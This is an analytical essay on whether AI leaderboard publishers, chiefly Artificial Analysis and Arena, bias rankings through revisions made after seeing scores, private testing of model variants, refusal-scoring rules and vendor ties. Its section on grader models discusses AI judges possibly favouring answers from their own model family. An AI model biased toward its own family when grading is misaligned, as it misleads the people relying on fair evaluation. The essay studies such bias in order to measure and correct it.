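A publisher can use a sound reason as a pretext for a revision. To defend the revision as maintenance, the publisher has to show that the reason would still have justified it if the scores had been reversed. For example, if Astra had led Fable 5.1 by five points on 3 September and the same revisions had then erased that lead, the publisher would need to show that they still made sense.

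The repairs would still have made sense, because the slow programs would still have been correct and the 16 answer keys still wrong. Retiring GPQA Diamond would also have made sense, provided the leading models' scores on it were bunched together.

The weights are much harder to defend in this way. A preference for realistic work and private questions explains why the publisher added AA-Briefcase to the index, but not why it chose a weight of 15% instead of 10% or 20%. GDP.pdf is public, so only the preference for realistic work supports its inclusion. Astra beat Fable 5.1 by seven percentage points on GDP.pdf. At a weight of 10%, that lead contributed 0.7 index points. Less than eight weeks later, the publisher halved the weight and recorded the cut in its changelog without giving a reason.

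Even when a repair passes this test, it is still unclear why the publisher looked for the fault when it did. AA-LCR had been in the index for 13 months when Artificial Analysis corrected its answer keys, a day after Astra's disappointing score. A rule set in advance would remove much of this doubt, and Akhtar and colleagues advise developers to write procedures for revision and retirement when they design a benchmark. Without such a rule, outsiders may be able to confirm that a fault was real, but not that the publisher would have looked for it if a different model had scored badly.

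## The case that revising after seeing the results biases the ranking

An honest publisher that makes only sound changes can still produce a biased ranking if it revises the index when a result looks wrong and leaves it alone when a result looks right. A change made because of how particular models scored is an outcome-dependent revision. Critics who take this view object to how a publisher decides when to revise, so they don't have to show that Artificial Analysis wanted to help OpenAI in September. Their objection comes from statistics, where researchers have found the same problem in their own work.

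### Choices made after seeing the data

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) shows how easily normal research practice can support a false claim. The researchers played 20 students either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or another tune. By their dates of birth, the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, a statistically significant difference. A song can't change anyone's age, but the researchers got this result from real data with legitimate methods by leaving some choices open until they had seen the numbers.

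They then used simulations to measure how much such choices matter. By convention, psychologists accept a finding if chance alone would produce it at most 5% of the time. Suppose a researcher tests 20 people in each of two groups, stops if the result is significant, and otherwise adds ten people per group and tests again. The rate of false findings rises to 7.7%. If the researcher also has three other choices like this, such as whether to drop an experimental condition, the rate reaches 61%. Simmons and colleagues attributed such choices to unclear decisions and the desire for a particular answer, rather than to bad intent. The option that gives the wanted answer tends to look like the right one.

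Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, added that the problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis, if different data would have led to a different analysis. They distinguish this from fishing, or running many analyses and reporting the best. Researchers often mistake this criticism for an accusation of fishing, and reply truthfully that they ran only one analysis. A publisher could likewise say truthfully that it never compared ten methods to see which ranking it liked, but it might still have acted differently if the famous model had come first.

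Planning a revision in advance removes some of these choices but not all. Artificial Analysis drew its September changes from its plans for version 5, but it still had to decide which ones to bring forward and when. Version 5 also dropped GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR, which both September versions had kept. The delay may have a mundane explanation, since one of the new tests, FrontierCode 2.0, had only just launched.

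Defensible methods can also give very different answers. In *Many hands make tight work*, Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015) gave 29 research teams the same football data and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant link and nine did not. The estimates ranged from a slight tendency in the opposite direction to a very strong effect, and the teams never agreed on a best method. An index publisher has similar freedom to choose its tests and weights.

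### How often the favoured model ends up ahead

Suppose models A and B are equally good, so that any defensible version of the index is equally likely to put either one ahead. The publisher expects A to lead. If the first version puts A ahead, the publisher keeps it. If not, the publisher revises the index once and accepts the new ranking.

A comes first straight away with probability 1/2. In the other half of cases it gets a second chance, and if the two versions are independent it wins half of those:

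1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

B has to win under both versions to finish first, which happens only a quarter of the time. The bias comes from revising only when B is ahead, since each version on its own gives A an even chance. If the publisher always revised once, regardless of who was ahead, A's probability of finishing first would be 1/2 again.

Real versions are not independent, because they share most of their tests. A model that trails on one version will probably trail on the next. Let G₁ and G₂ be A's lead over B in the two versions, and suppose that they follow a normal distribution with mean zero and correlation ρ. A ends up behind only if both leads are negative, which happens with probability 1/4 + arcsin ρ / 2π. So

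P(A ends ahead) = 1 − (1/4 + arcsin ρ / 2π)

The last column of the table covers the case where the publisher revises a second time if A is still behind, and every pair of versions has the same correlation.

| Correlation between versions | A ahead, at most one revision | A ahead, at most two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 65% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 61% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

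The weights give a rough estimate of ρ for the September versions. If A's lead on each test is an independent draw with the same spread, ρ depends only on how much weight the versions put on the same tests. It is about 0.75 between versions 4.1.1 and 4.2, and 0.89 between versions 4.2 and 4.3. At those correlations, a publisher that was willing to make both revisions but stopped as soon as A led would put A ahead about 67% of the time. The true percentage is probably lower, because this method treats the old and new editions of Terminal-Bench as unrelated. The estimate also doesn't show whether Artificial Analysis followed such a rule.

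The rule affects ranks more than scores. On average it adds σ(1 − ρ)/√(2π) to A's lead, where σ is the standard deviation of the lead across versions. If σ is three points and ρ is 0.8, A gains about a quarter of a point, which matters when two models are nearly tied but hardly at all when they are far apart. If B's true lead is twice σ, A comes out ahead in about 2% of versions, and a second, independent version raises A's chance to only 4.5%. Gelman and Loken likewise say that such choices do little harm in research when real differences are large and measurement errors are small.

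A low score that prompts a revision is probably partly bad luck, so even a neutral revision will tend to raise it. If A and B are equally good and A trails by five points, a new version with ρ = 0.8 will on average put A four points behind. Part of a model's recovery after a revision can therefore be expected without any favouritism.

The models at the top have probably had good luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the winner's curse, because the model in first place is often one that happened to suit the particular questions. The paper estimates the effect by repeatedly ranking the models on random samples of the questions. Across 14 benchmarks, its correction for the top model ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. Resampling the questions deals with luck in the questions, but it cannot remove the further selection that occurs when a publisher picks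 a method after seeing the scores.

### Whose scores get a second look

In the example, the publisher expected A to lead. Such expectations usually come from reputation, so well-known vendors benefit most from second looks.

*Fooling Ourselves* (Nuzzo, 2015) describes a general habit called asymmetric attention, in which people check surprising results closely and let expected ones through. One study it cites followed three molecular biology laboratories through 165 experiments. The scientists blamed the way they had run the experiment for 88% of the results that did not match their expectations, and they gave expected results little or no scrutiny. Another study looked for statistical errors in more than 250 psychology papers. More than 90% of the errors big enough to change whether a result counted as significant favoured the researchers' expectations.

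*Cargo Cult Science* (Feynman, 1974) describes a well-known case from physics. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron and got a value that was slightly too low. Later measurements crept up towards the right value instead of jumping to it. Feynman attributed this to physicists looking harder for errors when their number was well above Millikan's than when it was close to his.

When a famous model gets a disappointing score on a leaderboard, users, journalists and perhaps the vendor complain. An unfairly low score for an unknown vendor's model surprises nobody, so the publisher has no reason to look into it. Suppose a test has 100 questions, ten of them with wrong answer keys. The famous model A wrongly loses a mark on each of five of these questions, and the unknown model C on each of the other five, so the gap between the models is correct. The publisher then checks A's failed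 answers and repairs the five wrong keys it finds. If the test has a weight of 5%, A wrongly gains 0.25 index points on C. Every correction was right, but the comparison is now less accurate. Checking only A's failures also misses any wrong key that gave A a mark.

Reactions in South Korea followed this pattern in September. 서 (2026) reported in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* that GPT-6 Astra's low score had led people to doubt the index, especially since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had greeted the model as the arrival of artificial general intelligence. When the small Korean company Motif earlier scored unexpectedly well on the same index, people suspected it of benchmaxxing, or tuning a model to do well on tests instead of making it more capable. Both suspicions may have been reasonable, as Motif had done worse in the rest of the government's contest and Astra had done better on some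 other benchmarks. But people doubted the index when the score was lower than they expected and the vendor when it was higher, so both explanations brought the result closer to their expectations.

The studies Nuzzo describes were of scientists, so it is unclear how far this applies to index publishers. Artificial Analysis has also revised its index without an obvious surprising result to prompt the change, as in its August update.

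### Disagreement as a sign of a fault

The best reply to the critics is that people check every instrument against other instruments. If a thermometer reads 80°C in boiling water at sea level, we sensibly conclude that it is broken. Likewise, if an index rates a new model no better than its predecessor, but users see a clear improvement and other benchmarks show one, the publisher has good reason to suspect the index. Ignoring that evidence to stay consistent would be bad measurement practice.

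Surprising results do help people find real errors. Nuzzo reports that Gelman once published a paper with the wrong sign on a variable, and a student found the mistake years later. Gelman had missed it because the results looked reasonable. He said that errors of this kind often give ridiculous results, and then you go back and search until you find the problem.

Silberzahn and Uhlmann published a finding that Germans with noble-sounding surnames, such as König (king), were more likely to become managers. Simonsohn, one of the researchers behind the Beatles experiment, asked for their data because he doubted the finding, which nobody would have checked if it had seemed plausible. Repeating the original analysis gave the same result, but a better method showed no effect, and Silberzahn and Uhlmann publicly accepted the correction.

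Revising an index whenever the publisher's favourite trails can even make the ranking more accurate, as long as the favourite is the better model more than half the time. Suppose one of two models is better, and each version of the index independently has a 70% chance of putting it first. Without revisions, the ranking is right 70% of the time. If the publisher revises once whenever its favourite trails, the ranking is right 91% of the time when the favourite is the better model and 49% of the time when it isn't. If the favourite is better in four cases out of five, the ranking is right about 83% of the time overall.

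Critics reply that the extra accuracy comes from the publisher's expectations, which readers may already share. In the same example, the favourite is 2.3 times as likely to come first under the original method when it is the better model as when it isn't. With the second chance, that ratio falls to 1.8, so a buyer who already knows the favourite's reputation learns less from seeing it in first place. If the publisher kept revising until the favourite led, the buyer would learn nothing from seeing it there.

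Similarly, two indexes that agree support each other only if neither publisher has adjusted its method to match the other. Much the same kind of adjustment made the measurements after Millikan's seem to support each other. Rubin (2017), also titled *The garden of forking paths*, describes a smaller version of the problem. A researcher may drop a question from a questionnaire because removing it improves Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to different questions correlate. The remaining questions then look more consistent, even though the dropped question may have measured something real. An index publisher could likewise drop a test because its results disagree with the rest.

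A publisher would also have to decide which outside measure to match. For Astra, the Epoch AI scores that Lee reported and the Vals AI verdict in LeMagIT disagreed. Disagreement is a good reason to inspect an index, but it does not by itself show that the index is wrong, because two sound indexes can measure different abilities.

### Telling a correction from tuning

A publisher can answer much of this criticism by finding a fault in the test itself, such as a wrong answer key, that anyone with the source document can confirm. Simonsohn's surname analysis persuaded Silberzahn and Uhlmann because it was a better method, and they would have had much less reason to accept it if it had only given a more believable answer. But if the only argument for new weights is that the ranking now looks right, the publisher has tuned its index to produce that ranking.

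Feynman also suggested that a theory should explain more than the facts that inspired it, and the same check suits indexes. If a publisher revised its method because of Astra, a more plausible score for Astra is no evidence that the method has improved. It would be better evidence if the new version predicted how other or later models perform on work outside the index more accurately than the old version did.

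Correcting only genuine faults can still bias the ranking, as the example with ten wrong keys shows. The publisher also needs a rule for choosing what to check, which must apply equally to all vendors and cover surprisingly high scores as well as surprisingly low ones. Artificial Analysis defended each of its September changes but did not explain how it had decided what to check.

Even a rule that covers surprises in both directions can favour a famous vendor. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but the reputation of A's vendor makes everyone expect A to win by four points. If the publisher investigates any result at least five points away from that expectation, it will investigate when A trails by one point, but it won't investigate a lead for A unless the lead reaches nine points. To avoid this, a publisher would have to check every model's results to the same standard, or choose at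 random which ones to check.

Scientists have another remedy, blind analysis, in which they settle the method before they can see how it affects the answer. *Blind Analyses*, a set of teaching slides, describes an early example in which the physicist Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The calculation depended on an angle in the apparatus. Dunnington used a nominal 340 degrees until he had finished the analysis, then measured the real angle and put it in. He warned in 1932 that experimenters can unconsciously look for "corrections and refinements which shift the results in the desired direction".

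MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) argue for wider use of blind analysis across the sciences. Perlmutter, a Nobel-winning physicist, explains in PsyPost's *Blind analysis could reduce bias in social science biology research* that it can be as simple as asking a colleague to shuffle the data labels. He says blind analysis makes people look for errors whether or not the result is surprising.

An index publisher could have its staff check answers without knowing which model wrote them. This would work well for revising answer keys and graders, but less well for choosing tests and weights, because the staff may already know which models do well on the candidate tests.

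## The case that vendors' ties and special treatment shape the ranking

Publishers depend on the vendors they rank for access to new models before launch, and some sell services to AI companies. A publisher could choose its tests and weights without knowing which vendors they would help, and still favour a vendor through these dealings. It could do so in four ways: through money and early access, unequal treatment on a shared platform, scoring rules that suit one vendor's model, and grader models that a ranked vendor built.

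### Money and early access

The founders of Artificial Analysis, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, described two groups of paying customers in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026). Businesses that use AI subscribe to the company's reports, and companies that build AI, probably including some that it ranks, pay for private benchmarking. The founders said that nobody pays to be on the public website, and Cameron said "you can't pay us for better results". The company's investors include Andrew Ng, as well as Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who backed it through their start-up programme, AI Grant.

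A publisher that bans the sale of places in its ranking may still hesitate to upset a good client, even if the client never asks for anything. That pressure grows with the share of income that comes from vendors, and it may be stronger at Arena, a rival publisher that ranks models by users' votes. In *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, Asplund describes Arena's business as selling rankings and analytics back to AI labs, and estimates its revenue at $100 million a year in June 2026, up from $30 million in 2025.

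Early access is valuable to publishers too, because it lets them have results ready at launch. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before its release. A vendor could withhold such access from a publisher that displeased it. A publisher with early access also sees a model's score before the public does, so it could adjust its method without anyone noticing. In September, however, Artificial Analysis published GPT-6 Astra's 61 points on launch day and changed the index publicly afterwards, which would have been a clumsy way to help OpenAI.

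A vendor might also supply a better model for testing than the one it sells. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that the company guards against this with a "mystery shopper policy". It opens accounts that vendors can't trace to it and reruns its tests on the public service. He said vendors know about the policy and none has objected, because each wants to be sure its competitors can't cheat. This is a good check on the model, but it can't reveal whether a vendor has influenced the choice of tests.

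Vendors help to create some tests. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis and Google DeepMind jointly launched a benchmark of office work with complex visual files. It isn't part of the index, and Hill-Smith had said that Artificial Analysis would handle such partnerships carefully and disclose them. A test's subject can still favour its sponsor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used each model's overall ability to predict its score on individual tests. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test but worse than predicted on a test with images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. If that pattern still holds and the new benchmark enters the index, Google could gain even if the marking is fair.

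Ho and colleagues' paper sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which people cited in September against Astra's first score. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the paper's five authors. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks the company cited for Astra. Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, admits that it told contributors about the funding only if they asked, and now promises to name funders whenever it releases a benchmark.

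These ties don't seem to have decided the paper's results. It ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 highest, above the models from the company that funded it, and the researchers published their code. But anyone who uses Epoch's index to check Artificial Analysis is comparing two publishers that work with vendors.

### Private attempts on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed evidence of unequal treatment concerns Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns these votes into ratings using a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method closely related to Elo.

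In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 vendors, between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they crawled about 5,800 battles and recorded the unnamed models' responses about their identity. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which sells language models and had entered several in the Arena. They disclosed this and said the study grew out of their experience with the Arena.

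"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that a vendor could test several private versions of a model and then release whichever it liked. Meta had 27 private versions in the Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on the separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

Extra attempts raise a score even if all the versions are equally good, because of the winner's curse. The table shows the average effect if each measured rating differs from the true one by a random error with standard deviation σ.

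| Private versions | Average excess of the best rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 27 | 2.0σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |

The size of the effect therefore depends on σ, but the paper is inconsistent about the gain in its simulation. It gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The first would require a σ of about 65 points, and the second about 27.

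LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily. Its own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, which implies a spread (σ) of about 5 points. Luck alone could plausibly produce that spread, since 3,000 votes between evenly matched models give a standard error of about 6 points.

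The two sides also disagree about what counts as an unfair gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a note setting out the Arena's statistical objections, separates luck from real differences between versions, and argues that helping a vendor find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. An experiment by Singh and colleagues bears on both kinds of gain. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a vendor exploits that noise when it keeps the luckier result. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Some of that gap probably reflected a real difference between the versions.

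Even a real gain can be unfair if only some vendors get the chance to look for it. LMArena said that any vendor may submit as many versions as its capacity allows. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in the first months of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Those numbers don't fit a policy of favouring every large company, but they don't explain the 27 tested for Meta.

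LMArena also argued that luck fades as new users vote. It does, but slowly if the old votes still count. A lucky gain of 11 points after 3,000 votes would still be 6.6 points after 2,000 more.

The researchers called private testing an "unstated policy", which was only partly right. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the Arena, had publicly explained that vendors could test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. But the policy had evidently left unclear whether vendors could test multiple versions, since LMArena's reply promised to state explicitly that they may. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* now includes this rule.

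Llama 4 is also an example of how a vendor could use the system. Meta's high-scoring entry was an experimental version customised to please human voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly available version to the leaderboard. The Arena also pointed out that it publishes a score only for the model a vendor releases. Willison found this reply disappointing, because a vendor that tests dozens of models can still release the one with the best score and leave the others unpublished.

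### Data and retired models

Vendors whose models appear in more battles also see more of what users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI's 20.4%. Together, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7%, and 41 models with fully open licences had received 8.9%.

LMArena answered that open models made up 40.9% and accused the researchers of leaving out Llama and Gemma. The disagreement is mostly about labels, because the paper's two open groups add up to 38.6%.

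The paper also reports that individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while Reka, a start-up, never exceeded 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. That may be sensible for a website, but it gives the leading vendors more data they can use to stay ahead.

The researchers tested how useful the data is by training three copies of a small Cohere model, using Arena data for 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, the copies beat a small Llama model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. The Arena data apparently made the model better at Arena-style requests but not more capable in general.

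The researchers described the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% gain. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. The exact figure probably wouldn't carry over, but some advantage is likely, since 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. Bansal and Maini had also warned that vendors could tune models on the Arena data that the publisher released.

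Retiring a model is also a revision, and the Arena did not announce most of its retirements. It listed 47 models as retired, while Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles. The Arena had retired about 88% of open models, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. The gap is modest, and LMArena's policy allowed it to retire a model when newer or cheaper ones were better.

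Retiring a model can change the order of the models that remain. One simulation had four models and two kinds of task, and users' requests shifted from one kind to the other halfway through. Retiring one model at that point produced a different final ranking from keeping it. The retired model's old results still counted, but they came from a mix of tasks users no longer asked for.

The publisher has since changed several of these practices. It has kept a public list of retired models since June 2025 and a changelog since July 2025. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. A vendor that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

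Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and to set a public limit on private versions, such as three per vendor at a time. Arena adopted neither change, though these two would have dealt most directly with private attempts. Its policy still lets vendors test multiple versions, limited only by the system's capacity, and Arena still gives them the results privately. Such tests are common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300, alongside just over 400 public models.

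### Rules that fit one vendor's model

A scoring rule can apply to every vendor and still matter mainly to one, as happened with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's filters screened each request for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and AI engineering. Through the programming interface that most testers used, a flagged request was refused, but the tester could choose to have the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. Testers then had to decide which model's answer they were scoring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports what three of them did.

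| Tester | Treatment of refused tasks | Fable 5's result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Opus 4.8's answers count | 64.9 on the index, first place |
| Vals AI | Opus 4.8's answers count | 75.14% overall, 93.18% on GPQA Diamond |
| Vals AI | Refusals count as failures | 74.92% overall, 55.56% on GPQA Diamond |
| Agents' Last Exam | Affected tasks left out | 22.8%, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5 |
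| Agents' Last Exam | Opus 4.8's work counts | 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5 |

On the Vals AI index, the choice made almost no difference overall, but it moved Fable 5 from second to 94th place on GPQA Diamond. That test had a 6% weight in version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, so a swing of this size would change a model's score on that index by 2.3 points.

Artificial Analysis saw Opus 4.8 step in for Fable 5 on about 8% of tasks. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 was at most 3.5 points. If the affected tasks carried 8% of the index's weight and Opus 4.8 earned at least 44% of the marks on them, counting them as failures for Fable 5 would have erased that lead.

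A customer who turns the stand-in on gets the combined service, so scoring the combination is reasonable. But Artificial Analysis may not treat other cases the same way. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that a model's score may fall when the vendor's service blocks a question, though it calls the effect immaterial. A vendor without a stand-in therefore loses marks that Anthropic could keep.

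Artificial Analysis also refuses to use vendors' own document-reading features in GDP.pdf, because they are added on top of the model and would spoil a comparison between models. Anthropic's filters and stand-in are also added on top of the model, but Artificial Analysis included them, so it scored the product there and only the model in GDP.pdf. Either approach is defensible, but a publisher that can choose between them case by case could use that choice to help a vendor. Reporting both scores, as Vals AI did, removes most of that opportunity.

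Vendors also have a say in the test settings. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its words. Artificial Analysis sets it to 0.6 for reasoning models and 0 for others, unless the vendor recommends another value. A single value could handicap models tuned for different settings, and every vendor can make a recommendation. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, went further and let a vendor choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The later policy omits the sentence that allowed this.

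Some rules hurt a group of models without naming any vendor. HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis added to its index in October, has 272 questions with images among its 1,000. A model that can't take images gets only the text but is still marked on all 1,000 questions. Because the test has a 10% weight, such a model can lose up to 2.7 index points. The earlier version of the test used only questions without images, so this change helped every vendor whose models can take them. The rule is fair if buyers want models that handle images, but not if the index is meant to compare reasoning alone.

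Publishers also list some models at more levels of reasoning effort than others. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that Claude Opus 5 joined the text leaderboard at two levels in July, while GPT-6 Astra joined at only one in September. A second row gives a vendor another chance at a lucky score, but the benefit is small when the measurements are precise. If the Artificial Analysis index is accurate to plus or minus one point 95% of the time, as Hill-Smith said, adding a second effort level that performs equally well would raise a vendor's best score by about 0.3 points on average. Lower effort levels usually do worse, so the benefit would normally be smaller.

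### Grader models that vendors build

A grader model may prefer answers that resemble its own. In version 4.0 of its index, Artificial Analysis used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the only judge of GDPval-AA, the test of work tasks. According to Latent Space's notes on the interview, the company had tested this judge extensively and found that it did not favor its own answers. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that the top three places on the test went to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Google's absence from the top three is mildly reassuring, but a judge biased toward Google's models could still rank them below clearly better rivals.

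People can show a similar preference. Since March 2026, Arena has turned some ordinary chats into battles partway through. According to its changelog, voters in these battles favoured models from the same organisation as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term to its statistical model that estimates this advantage and removes it from the ratings. A publisher with several AI judges could use the same method to remove each judge's preference for models from its own family.

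The most obvious case to examine is version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, from August, which made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the grader for Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience. OpenAI's GPT-4o had already graded Humanity's Last Exam, so the weight of tests with an OpenAI grader rose from 12% to 30%. The largest gain Artificial Analysis reported was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. If Luna had strongly favoured OpenAI's models, they should have gained the most.

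This is only weak evidence against bias. The same update changed the tasks and grading of τ³-Banking, which had a 14% weight, and Muse Spark's gain could have come from that test. The gain would have required an average rise of 9 percentage points on the three regraded tests, or 19 on τ³-Banking alone. A single large gain also does little to rule out a small preference. To detect one, an outsider would have to compare the average change for OpenAI's models with the average for other vendors' models, or have graders from different vendors mark the same answers.

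The type of test also affects how much discretion a grader has. On the three regraded tests, Luna mostly checks whether a reply agrees with an official answer, which leaves little room for taste. Judging the quality of a report or a piece of code leaves more.

OpenAI's graders have gained influence since August. In version 5.0.1, Luna marks AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf, and the newer GPT-6 Luna judges part of FrontierCode. Together these tests make up 45% of the index. If these graders wrongly raised OpenAI's scores on all of them by one percentage point, the index would rise by 0.45 points. That could reorder two close models, though Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still led Astra when version 5.0 came out.

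Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges in AA-Briefcase, with one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It assigns each comparison to only one judge and divides the work evenly among the three, so their preferences should partly cancel out over many comparisons.

Suppose each judge picks its own family's work 60% of the time when two pieces are equally good, and is neutral between other families. When an Anthropic model is compared with an OpenAI model, Anthropic's judge picks the Anthropic work 60% of the time, OpenAI's judge 40% and the third judge 50%, which averages to 50%. Against a model from Meta, which has no judge on the panel, the average is 53.3%, an advantage of about 23 Elo points, or 0.17 index points at the test's 15% weight. If Anthropic's model were the only judge, the advantage would be about 70 Elo points, or 0.53 index points.

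A mixed panel therefore keeps any of the three vendors whose models are judges from gaining an advantage over the other two, but gives all three a small advantage over everyone else. Artificial Analysis could reduce that advantage by adding judges from other vendors, if they were good enough. In September the company also updated the judges that compare pieces of work, and two of the new ones, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are on the leaderboard.

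### What a tie is evidence of

A tie gives a publisher a motive or an opportunity to favour a vendor, but it is evidence about a particular revision only if it helps predict who gained. Artificial Analysis tested a model early for Anthropic, launched a benchmark with Google DeepMind and relies heavily on OpenAI's graders. A critic could have cited one of these ties to explain a September gain for any of the three companies. OpenAI's Astra gained at the expense of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but this result gives little support to the claim that ties shaped the revision, because they could also have explained the opposite result.

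A large contract signed shortly before a revision, or a vendor's request for a particular test, would be much stronger evidence that the vendor influenced the ranking. A critic would still have to show that the publisher would have acted differently without the contract or request, because a vendor can ask for a change that the index needed anyway.

The Chatbot Arena study is stronger than an argument based on vendors' ties because the researchers counted private versions, battles and retirements directly. They found that Meta had far more attempts than most vendors, but they couldn't tell how many points Meta gained from those attempts because they never saw the scores of its private models.

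## Reconstructing the record of revisions and testing it for a pattern

Showing that a publisher tends to favour a vendor requires a series of revisions. Artificial Analysis publishes one in the version history on its methodology page. The first step is to check whether that list is complete, because missing entries could create a pattern or hide one.

### Checking the log against announcements

The easiest check is to compare the version history with what the publisher announced at the time. For version 4.2, Artificial Analysis announced that it had improved the sampling in its two Elo-rated tests and reset their reference points, but it left both changes out of the version history. For version 4.3, it listed the new handling of page images in GDP.pdf in the version history, but mentioned the change in neither its article announcing the version nor the changelog it posted on X.

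An auditor can also use two incomplete lists to estimate roughly how many changes are missing from both. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the log has n₁ changes, the announcements have n₂, and m changes appear in both, the total is about n₁n₂/m. For the two September versions, the log has 9 changes and the announcements have 10, with 8 in common. The estimated total is 11.25, barely more than the 11 changes the two lists already contain together. The method assumes that the lists are independent, but the same company wrote both. It can detect careless omissions, but a change that the company wanted to hide would be missing from both lists.

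The log lists versions 4.3.1 and 4.3.2, but Artificial Analysis does not seem to have announced them separately. In version 4.3.1 it replaced the judges that compare pieces of work, and in version 4.3.2 it refitted the Elo ratings. Anyone who followed only the announcements would think that version 4.3 had lasted unchanged until version 5. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 29 September 2026) helps date version 4.3.2 because it already uses the refitted editions of both tests.

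The log's dates have become less precise. Artificial Analysis gave the start day for each version from 2.0 to 3.0, between February and September 2025, but since then it has given only the month. Readers can't tell from the log alone whether version 4.2 came before or after GPT-6 Astra. The company clearly has the dates, because a September copy of its home page, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, includes a feed that dates each new article and model to the day. The feed has a "Methodology updated" entry for version 4.3 on 7 September, but only an article entry for version 4.2.

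The entry for version 4.0, which covers January to June 2026, doesn't date the changes it lists. These include two grader model replacements, a smaller set of Terminal-Bench tasks and new reference values for GDPval-AA, so two scores labelled 4.0 may come from slightly different methods. That could explain why VentureBeat put the top models at 50 or below, while *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gave GPT-5.2 a score of 51. Since August, the company has improved on this by giving grader changes their own version numbers.

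The log has also become more detailed about weights. The entries for versions 2.1, 2.2 and 3.0 contain only the words "Updated weightings", so nobody could recalculate an old score from them, but the entries for versions 4.2 and 4.3 list the weight of every test.

Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026), the log for Google's Android programming benchmark, dates every entry to the day and lists the models archived as well as those added. But one entry for 8 July reads only "We've updated Android Bench", so an auditor can't always work out what changed, even with exact dates.

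### Archived pages and saved scores

Publishers can also rewrite the articles in which they first reported a score. Artificial Analysis published its launch article on Astra on 3 September and had replaced the text at the same address by 9 September. OODA Loop reproduced part of the original, in which Artificial Analysis saw "distinct stories" in its two main indexes. In that version, Astra equalled Claude Fable 5 on the coding index at less than half the cost, but on the Intelligence Index it performed about as well as its predecessor at a higher price. In the new text, Astra is tied for first place on both indexes.

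The new article has the later date and no note about the earlier text. On its model page of 3 September, Artificial Analysis put the cost of running Astra at $1.67 per task, but the new article puts it at $3.26. The figure changed because it is an average over the index's tasks, which were now different, and not because OpenAI had raised its prices.

Updating the article was reasonable because readers choosing a model want current scores. But someone who follows a link from a 3 September news story no longer finds the result that started the dispute. A dated note and a link to the old text would have served both kinds of reader.

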